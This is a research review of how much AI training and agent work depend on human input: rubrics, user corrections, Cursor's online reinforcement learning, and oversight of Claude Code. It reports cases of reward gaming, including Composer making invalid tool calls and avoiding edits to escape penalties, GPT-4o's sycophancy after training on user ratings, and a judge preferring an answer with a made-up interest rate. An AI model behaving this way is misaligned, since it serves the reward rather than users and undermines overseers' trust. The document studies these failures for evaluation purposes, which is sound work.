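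More computation didn't help the judges write better criteria. When GPT-4o mini produced 32 rubrics per request instead of 4, its accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%. The problem seems to be that models tend to list general qualities of a good answer and miss the point where the two answers differ. One request was for Java code to convert "all the cases" of one database language into another. The human rubric required an admission that this was unrealistic, followed by code for a stated subset. The model's rubric required particular software libraries, so the judge rejected the honest answer.

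#### Other human data can close the gap

A different kind of human data fixes most of this. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) started from about 36,600 existing examples in which one answer had been preferred to another. A model proposed criteria to explain each choice, and the method kept those that best separated the answers in close pairs. Using these criteria, a judge scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% with human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. The 0.3-point gap from human rubrics amounts to about three pairs.

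So rubrics written for each request may be unnecessary if the developer already has enough comparisons. The result probably overstates the method's performance a little, because RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training examples. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the two sets still share a style and a pool of annotators.

Safety was the exception, at 83.8% compared with 92.5% with human rubrics. This gap amounts to only about seven pairs, because safety makes up just 7% of RubricBench, or 80 pairs. GPT-OSS-120B's result with its own rubrics is better evidence that models write lax safety criteria, since it got only 39 of those 80 pairs right. *RUBAS* (2026) similarly found that, on 200 training cases about agents' safety, rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than those by three leading models, although the overall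 scoring patterns were similar.

#### Better models may need experts more

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) report a more recent test with stronger models. They took GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions and had the model edit each answer until it met every criterion in a model-written rubric. They then counted how many of the physicians' criteria that the original answer had failed were met by the edited one. Rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B led to no improvement, and rubrics by Claude Opus 5 led to a small one.

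The reverse edit worked much better. When the model changed its answers to fail the model-written rubric, the answers also failed many of the physicians' criteria. A model-written rubric can therefore help a developer detect that a health chatbot has got worse, but is of little use for improving a good one.

This seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a small model learned nearly as much from model-written rubrics as from physician-written ones. One explanation is that a weak model makes many elementary mistakes, which almost any rubric will catch. GPT-5.6 Terra presumably no longer makes most of these mistakes, and its remaining errors are omissions that a physician would notice but another model wouldn't. If this is right, the best models depend most on expert criteria, and experiments with small models understate that dependence. But Skalnes and colleagues edited answers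 rather than training a model, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

#### How much human data is enough

Even where human judgments help, a developer may not need many of them. On RubricBench, Gemini 3 Flash was right 58.0% of the time with its own criteria, 75.4% with two human criteria per request and 85.3% with up to eight. Most requests had four to six human criteria, so two were usually a third to a half of the set, but they produced about 64% of the gain from using them all. For GPT-4o mini, they produced 68%.

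In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) found an even steeper curve across eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. Replacing up to 90% of the human training examples with synthetic ones did little harm, but replacing the last 10% made performance drop sharply. An evaluator who tested only a 50% cut would conclude that the human data hardly mattered.

Developers can also reuse existing human work. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped thousands of physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 general ones, such as staying faithful to the laboratory results in the question. They report that models trained with these 29 came close to models trained on the physicians' separate criteria for each conversation. Experts helped to sort the groups and checked about 500 of the assignments, which is far less work than writing new criteria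 for every question. *ARES* (2026) describes another method, in which a model generates questions and rubrics from documents that people wrote long ago. Both methods replace continuing expert work with work already done, which lowers adapted dependence for as long as the old criteria still reveal faults in new models.

### Where the comparisons go wrong

#### The judge shares the model's mistakes

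One request in RubricBench was to work out what savings of 120,000 would come to in 30 years, but it gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point this out. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic at whatever rate the answer assumed, so the judge preferred an answer that had made up a rate of 3%. A model trained against that rubric would learn to make up interest rates, and its score would rise. An experimenter who also used that rubric for the final test would find no loss in quality from replacing people.

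Gunjal and colleagues reduced this problem by testing every model against physicians' criteria. However, GPT-4o mini applied the criteria in both training and the final test, so a model could still have benefited from that judge's weaknesses. A judge can also make bad decisions when the criteria are good. In one RubricBench case, the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the human rubric required, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better.

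Some methods for improving rubrics could build in the same blind spot. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and drops a criterion if the weaker model passes it clearly more often. This is usually sensible, since such a criterion is probably faulty. But if the stronger model is more likely to invent an interest rate, the method would drop the one criterion that could correct this. The best safeguard is to have people grade a random sample of the final answers without knowing which model wrote them.

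#### The human labels come from a chatbot

Data companies forbid their workers to use AI because customers are paying for human expertise, but some workers use it anyway. According to 科技迷M, a retail expert had to write tasks that a model would fail, and her time limit fell from 8 hours to 3.5. She then asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change a task so that they would fail it, and had another chatbot make the text sound more human.

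When a chatbot writes some of the labels credited to people, human input looks less valuable than it is. Suppose labels written by people would raise a score by 10 points more than a model's labels, but 30% of the "human" labels came from a chatbot. If the effects simply add up, the measured advantage will be 7 points. An evaluator should ask how the data company detects AI use, and ideally pay a few experts to redo part of the work under observation.

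#### Nobody outside knows what went in

The experiments above trained models with a few billion weights, because outsiders can't retrain commercial models. They also can't tell how much human data went into those models. OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions professionals' contributions without giving an amount, and the workers usually know the customer only as "the client".

In these experiments, "no human labels" means no new human labels. The models that wrote rubrics and judged answers had already been trained on human feedback, in unknown amounts. Pretraining data from after 2022 also contains many answers by chatbots trained the same way. Replacing human feedback with AI feedback therefore measures dependence on new human judgments, while earlier ones still influence the AI feedback.

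A study can't measure how much a model depends on human input unless it compares that input with an automated substitute. Tkachenko and colleagues report that a model trained on their automatic rubrics did 4.5% better than one trained on a rival method's, but they didn't train a model on experts' rubrics. In a study by Mehta and colleagues, a small model met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria after training on 1,000 requests with expert rubrics, but they didn't try model-written rubrics for the same requests. Handshake AI, where Tkachenko and colleagues work, and Surge AI both sell expert data.

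### What developers pay for human work

Few outsiders can test commercial models this way, so many people look at spending instead. The best figures are for Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported from financial documents that Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of the year. About 91% came from AI model developers, and Mercor has named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers.

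A Chinese-language summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, by 茄子 (2026), adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $410 million in six months. This is consistent with the gross margin the summary gives, which was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 27% in 2025. Mercor says that some 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so average pay would be a little over $500 a week, or about 12 hours at $45 an hour. Few of them can be working full time, and many have no guarantee of work the following week.

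Mercor's first-half revenue was 70% higher than its revenue for the whole of 2025, which implies about $360 million for that year and a yearly rate that had more than tripled. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that annualised revenue reached $3 billion at the end of October 2026. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for expert knowledge grows as models become more capable. Foody has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the sales figures and the experiment by Skalnes and colleagues both fit it.

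Mercor is also preparing for developers to want something other than people's judgments. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that it bought Deeptune in July. Deeptune designs simulated training environments for agents, which some researchers expect to replace part of human feedback. Mercor told investors that model developers would supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and that most of the rest would come from other companies that want to test or adapt models. It also plans an office in Asia, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

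#### Comparing pay with spending on computing

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, or $3.5 billion per half-year. Mercor paid its contractors about 12% of that half-year figure in the first half of 2026, for work for all of its customers. The true ratio of contractor pay to computing spending is probably much lower, because developers' computing budgets have grown since 2024 and OpenAI is only one of Mercor's customers. But other suppliers also pay contractors, and developers hire some experts directly, which would raise the ratio. Nobody has published a total for either kind of spending, so the 12% figure is best taken as a sign that developers spend several times more on computing than on contractors.

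At this ratio, a developer could double its spending on experts without much effect on its total costs, so it has little financial reason to accept a worse model to save on labels. It might still replace people because using models is faster and better protects secrets. Synthetic data was already cheap in 2024, when Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data* put the cost of generating a trillion tokens with GPT-4o at about $7.5 million. Developers have still bought more human work every year.

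The ratio doesn't measure how much worse the models would be without the experts. InstructGPT's human data cost very little compared with the computing used to train GPT-3, yet it mattered more to users than a hundredfold difference in model size.

Growth in spending on expert data is somewhat better evidence, because it suggests that developers, who can run experiments that outsiders can't, still expect the next batch to be worth more than it costs. But one data supplier's sales may grow because it takes customers from its rivals, and a developer competing with others may buy data as a precaution, before testing whether a model could have written it.

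## Measuring what users' corrections add

Developers pay contractors to compare answers, but users make similar judgments for free whenever they tell a chatbot that it has the wrong year or delete code it has just written. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correction can fix the current answer, but the model retains nothing afterwards unless it is updated.

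An evaluator can measure how much corrections improve the current answer by having the same model rewrite the same faulty answer with and without the user's message. Measuring what corrections add to later models requires training one copy of the model on users' reactions and another without them.

The evaluator also has to decide which reactions to count. Explicit signals are ratings, such as a thumbs down, while implicit signals are things people do for their own reasons, such as accepting a suggestion, editing it or complaining. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *DRIFT* that 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions. Complaints are more common. In a collection of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, an AI model classed users as dissatisfied in 12% and satisfied in 5%. An experiment that removed only the rating buttons would leave most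 user feedback in place.

### Fixing the present answer

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran the most direct test in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took 1,000 cases from public collections of real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. A model rewrote each answer twice, once with the user's objection and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the objection and judged whether each rewrite addressed it.

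The objection raised the share of faults fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

In a second experiment, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of error into answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests. One kind removed a crucial detail, so that a command to delete inactive accounts might delete every account. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote short, casual complaints in the style of a real user.

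The table applies the formula for dependence with a baseline of zero, since the original answers contained the faults.

| Faults | Model | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 53% | 26% | 0.51 |
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 86.3% | 0.10 |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 49.2% | 0.39 |

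(For the last row, the paper's text gives 77.9% and 42.7%, but the figures here match its breakdown by type of error.)

Vague complaints also helped, but less than specific ones. In a smaller test on planted errors, telling the model how to fix the error raised the share fixed by about 9 percentage points for Gemini and 32 for Qwen. Pointing out the problem without giving the solution raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and saying only "wrong" raised it by about 3 and 10.

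These figures leave out part of what users contribute. Even when the model received no feedback, the researchers told it to improve its answer. In an ordinary chat, a user's complaint usually prompts the second attempt, and without it the fault would stay. The 0.21 figure therefore describes a product that automatically rewrites its answers, so it is closer to a measure of adapted dependence than of immediate dependence.

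The researchers also removed about half of the objections because they wouldn't help other people with the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that shouldn't change everybody's recipe. But it matters a great deal to the person asking, and the model can't work it out alone. The answer a user is currently getting therefore probably depends on their input more than the table suggests.

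However, the results from real conversations rest on a weak measurement. Human annotators checked a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's decisions about which faults the rewrites had fixed. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. The fault-fixing measure also favours rewrites that used the feedback, because it is based on whether the rewrite did what the user wanted, and users are sometimes wrong. The rise from 70% to 89% suggests that complaints help, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

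### The blind spot of AI judges

Developers often measure progress by asking a model which of two answers is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this for the real conversations, without showing the judge model the user's objection. The judge preferred the rewrite Gemini produced without feedback in 55% of cases and the one it produced with feedback in 33%.

They then looked only at cases in which the rewrite with feedback had fixed the fault and the other had not. The judge should have preferred the rewrite with feedback every time, but it did so in 34% of 215 cases for Gemini and 54% of 274 for Qwen.

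This could explain why earlier research was discouraging. Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that users' feedback was a noisy signal for training. In their comparison, a model that scores answers preferred those written from scratch to those that used the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reproduced that preference but argue that it comes from bias in the scoring model. However, Wang and colleagues note that Liu's team also trained models on improved answers and found some benefit on short tasks but little on complex ones. Bias in the scoring model might explain part of that result too, but nobody has shown that it does.

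One likely reason for the blind spot is that models tend to miss the same faults when judging answers as when rewriting them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's rewrites of answers with planted errors. Gemini chose the corrected version 88% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, and 72% when it had needed feedback. Style also plays a part, because rewrites made without feedback had more changes to tone and formatting, which the judge seemed to like.

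The low kappa weakens this finding too. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong about which rewrite fixed a fault, some of the judge's apparent mistakes were correct choices. With planted errors, where the measurement is much more reliable, the judge chose correctly in 55% of cases for Gemini and 81% for Qwen. So the blind spot is real but probably smaller than 34% suggests, and it is worst when the judge isn't much stronger than the model it is judging. An evaluator can reduce it by showing the judge the user's objection, or by using tasks where a program can check the answer.

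### Training on what the user says next

A complaint doesn't include the right answer, so it is not obvious how to train on it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the model as its own teacher, a method called self-distillation.

Suppose a user asks a model for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, gets the reply "Yes, water is wet," and complains that they wanted only one word.

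1. The method calculates how probable each token of the reply was, given the conversation up to that point.
2. It adds the complaint to the prompt and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again.
3. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio,

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for token $y_i$, $x$ is the conversation, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far.

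4. Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and those with a negative value less likely, in a prompt that no longer contains the complaint.

If the comma after "yes" had a probability of 0.6 before the complaint and 0.06 after it, its value would be $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3, and the model would learn to stop before the comma. If the user had instead changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the probabilities would barely change, so the model would barely change either.

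Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained a lot of feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions. The IFEval gain is smaller but isn't affected by what the AI judge misses. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large, and the score on difficult mathematics and coding requests fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

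A test on the smaller Qwen3-4B suggests that the benefit came from the users. Training the model to imitate the chatbot's side of the same conversations halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9. Self-distillation raised that score to 46.1 but lowered the model's score on difficult mathematics and coding requests from 9.0 to 7.8.

The chatbot answers in these conversations came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so complaints about old models can still improve newer ones. The developer was drawing on a stock of existing complaints, so this experiment would not have been affected if users had stopped making new ones.

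Wang and colleagues trained models to prefer their own new answers to the ones users had complained about. On WildBench, a test built from real requests, this added about 3 points to the starting scores of 48.7 for a model with 7 billion weights and 55.1 for one with 14 billion. The methods they compared this with also used users' reactions, so the study can't show how much would be lost without those reactions.

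*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that training on both shoppers' behaviour and their corrections in conversation worked better than training on either alone, and better than having the model correct itself while answering.

### When learning from users makes a model worse

Feedback can also do harm. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied models small enough to run on a phone as they learned from simulated users over two weeks to a year. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 shopping tasks a day on a simulated website. Each night, it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful.

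When the judge knew the true outcomes, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to interpret the shoppers' reactions. Some shoppers were polite even when the shopping model failed. One asked for loafers, got nothing, and left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The separate model classified this as full approval, so the shopping model learned from the failed attempt. In three of five runs, lessons like this one reduced the score to between 0 and 3 after the first night, and it never recovered.

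A better reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With it, four of five runs scored close to the runs with true outcomes for two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare and provided about 2 lessons a day instead of 20, and by day 60 those four runs' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why they fell, since other runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons.

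Even when users' reactions are read correctly, they can mislead a model if users can't see what happened. In a customer-service test, customers thanked the agent for changes to bookings or orders that it had not made properly. About 80% of the conversations accepted on the basis of customers' reactions were failures. After learning from the accepted conversations, a model with 1.7 billion weights completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. In a case like this, dependence on users' feedback is negative, because the model would have done better without it. But part of the decline had another cause, since the score fell to 13% even when the model learned only from true successes.

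Across 97 two-week shopping runs, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp notes that this is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night gives cleaner evidence. Of the 20 shopping runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that run never learned from anything.

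The users were simulated and the models were tiny, so the exact figures won't carry over to commercial products. But customers who can't check the result will probably be a problem there too, since people increasingly give agents work that they don't inspect.

### Cursor's training loop

The best public account of a company training on its users' behaviour comes from Cursor, a code editor that became Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

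Cursor began with Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

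$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it.

The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming they worked the same amount. The model therefore mostly learned from users' reactions when not to make a suggestion. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old version made.

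In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

1. Programmers use the current version, and Cursor's software turns their reactions into rewards. Each cycle draws on billions of tokens of use.
2. Cursor calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
3. The new version takes a set of coding tests, to check that it hasn't become worse in some unexpected way.
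4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users, and their reactions start the next cycle.

The whole process takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best with users' reactions to the version of Composer that Cursor is training. It therefore depends more on continuing human input than the experiments with old conversations did. Cursor also trains Composer on simulated coding tasks, but finds it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

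In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% sooner. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margin of error, and they don't make clear whether these changes are relative or in percentage points.

#### Why a small gain doesn't settle the question

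The 2% or 3% improvement in the A/B test shows what some additional training achieved over some period, starting from a model that could already do the job. Composer's dependence on its users is how much performance it would lose if all such training stopped, which could be larger because small gains can accumulate. At one update every five hours, Composer would receive about 1,750 updates a year. If each raised the share of lasting edits by 0.01%, far too little for most A/B tests to detect, the gains would compound to about 19% after a year.

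The total could also be much smaller. The first few updates might bring most of the benefit, with later ones only keeping up with new programming tools. Cursor might get similar gains from simulated tasks or paid programmers.

Cursor could start two copies of the model from the same point and give both the same simulated training for six months, but let only one also learn from users. The gap between the two at the end would measure what users had contributed. If the copy that didn't learn from users received the best available substitute for their reactions, the gap would instead measure adapted dependence.

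The computing budget doesn't show how much users' corrections add, either. Cursor's current product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 to Cursor's own additional training and the rest to the open model it was built on. But that training includes simulated tasks, and the page gives no separate figure for learning from users.

### Gaming the signal

A model trained on users' reactions learns to produce whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what users need. Composer did this in at least two ways, one of which involved the tool calls it makes to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

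The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Asking is often right, but the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor's staff noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch than a simulation does, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible for broken code, where the failure is obvious, but less so when the user enjoys the result.

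OpenAI had that problem with a GPT-4o update that it finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

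OpenAI's checks before release had looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A/B tests are usually the best evidence of immediate dependence, but this one had the same weakness as the training. If users' ratings are used both to train a model and to judge whether it has improved, the test will show a gain even when the ratings have made the model worse. The evaluator needs a separate measure, such as an expert review of a sample of conversations or a check weeks later on whether the advice turned out well.

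## Measuring how much AI agents rely on the people directing them

An engineer who stops a coding agent halfway through a bad edit may prevent an hour of wasted work or save the whole task. To measure how much the agent relied on her, an evaluator has to count and test each kind of human involvement separately.

| What the person does | What a log can count | How to test whether the agent needs it |
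|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Detail in the first request | Cut the request to one line |
| Plans the work | Share of planning decisions the person makes | Let the agent choose the approach |
| Approves actions | Share approved by hand, and share refused | Approve everything automatically, on an isolated copy of the system |
| Answers questions | Questions per task | Answer every question with "use your judgment" |
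| Interrupts | Share of turns interrupted | Restart from the same point and let the agent carry on |
| Repairs the work | Share of the output the person rewrites | Score the output before the repair |
| Accepts the result | Share of results sent back | Skip the review and count the faults that turn up later |

Evaluators have to test an agent without the person directing it to learn how much it needs her, because counts of her involvement don't measure this. Suppose an agent carries out 20 tasks and asks permission ten times in each, and the person refuses 4 of the 200 requests. She was present for 100% of the actions and changed 2% of them. An evaluator then replays the tasks with automatic approval and finds that three of the refused actions would each have ruined a different task, while the fourth was harmless. Without her, the agent would have completed 17 tasks instead of 20, so its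 dependence is 0.15 against a baseline of no human input.

Nearly all the published evidence on agents in everyday use consists of counts.

### What users of Claude Code do

The largest studies come from Anthropic. One of them, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), divides sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, into turns. A turn starts when Claude begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

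Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell 39% between August and December 2025, from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. This is the best published sign that a coding agent has come to need less help, but the two figures cover different work, because the intervention average isn't limited to the hardest tasks. Claude also judged which tasks were difficult and which had succeeded. Some of the improvement may have come from staff getting better at using the tool over the five months.

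Outside the company, people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad step when Claude asks. Once they turn off these requests, they have to watch and interrupt instead. An evaluator who counted only approvals would conclude that experienced users supervise less, while counting only interruptions would suggest that they supervise more.

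Claude Code requires approval by default, so part of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex ones. Claude made these classifications too. When Anthropic's researchers checked them by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. If a tenth of the positive classifications were wrong, the true overall figure would be about 66%. The estimate could also be too low, because a customer's staff may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

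Even an accurate 73% would be a measure of presence. It includes a person who pressed "yes" without reading.

#### Why the work stops

The study's breakdown of why turns end is more useful for judging need. Claude grouped the reasons from 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user pick an approach | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
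| To collect test results and other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or overdoing the job | 17% |
| Because the request was unclear or unfinished | 13% | They could carry on without more help | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To have an action approved | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Of the listed reasons for interrupting, only corrections and changed requirements clearly involved giving the agent something it lacked, and they account for 37% of interruptions. Another 14% came from people who no longer wanted the agent's help or wanted to do the next part themselves. A count of interruptions therefore greatly overstates how often people supply knowledge or direction.

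Claude's own stops are just as mixed. A user could prevent most of the requests for passwords by granting access in advance, without any improvement in the model. The 35% in which Claude offered a choice are harder to interpret, because it might have picked the same option as the user. A developer could easily check by having the agent record its preferred option before the user replies. Most of those stops would be unnecessary if users chose a different option only one time in twenty, but the agent would be relying on them heavily if they did so half the time.

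### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and classified them as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

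On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions. Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions itself.

These percentages weight every decision equally, so choosing which customers' records to delete counts the same as naming a variable. They also don't show what Claude would have decided if the user had said nothing.

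#### Experts and novices

The study then rated each user's expertise in the task, which is different from their job. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce counts as an expert on that script. Anthropic called a session a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of their sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit.

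Sessions that ran into trouble showed a similar pattern. Novices abandoned 19% of them without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Verified success was 15% in sessions directed by novices and 28–33% in those directed by more experienced users. In the dependence formula, these figures would give a loss of about half when a novice's direction replaces a more experienced user's. But that loss may partly reflect other differences between the sessions, because the study compared different users' sessions and didn't perform an ablation by removing experts from their own. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation, which removes some of these differences, but experts may still choose tasks that Claude handles well or work in tidier code. The comparison also can't show what Claude would achieve without human direction,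 because novices still give directions.

The measures of expertise and success also overlap, because one sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify and one sign of success was passing tests. Someone who asks for tests is therefore more likely to be rated an expert and more likely to have their success counted as verified, even if the finished code is no better. On the looser measure of at least partial success, which doesn't require such evidence, novices reached 77% and the others 91–92%, a relative loss of only about 16%.

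An experiment could measure how much agents rely on the people directing them by randomly assigning the same tasks to an expert with an agent, a novice with an agent, and an agent with only the written request.

### Agents tested without help

Tests of models' abilities usually have the agent work without human help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

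The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the time a person takes, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability of success is one half.

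METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were still growing fast but had become harder to measure.

Horizons look much longer than turns in everyday use. In February, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, while the median Claude Code turn took 45 seconds and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that horizons and turn lengths aren't directly comparable, but still took the gap as a sign that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle.

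The gap between five hours and 42 minutes is poor evidence for that. Five hours is how long a person would need, while 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, it does seven hours of human work in 42 minutes. METR's tasks also come with everything needed to solve them, whereas a real task may depend on something the client said on the phone. And METR's horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, a success rate few people would accept for changes to a payroll system. Anthropic has better evidence in the longest turns, which grew steadily from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, without jumping when new models came out. If the models' ability had been the only limit, new releases should have produced jumps.

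The horizons are uncertain. METR also reported in January that a new set of tasks had raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon estimated at five hours could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 11.5 hours.

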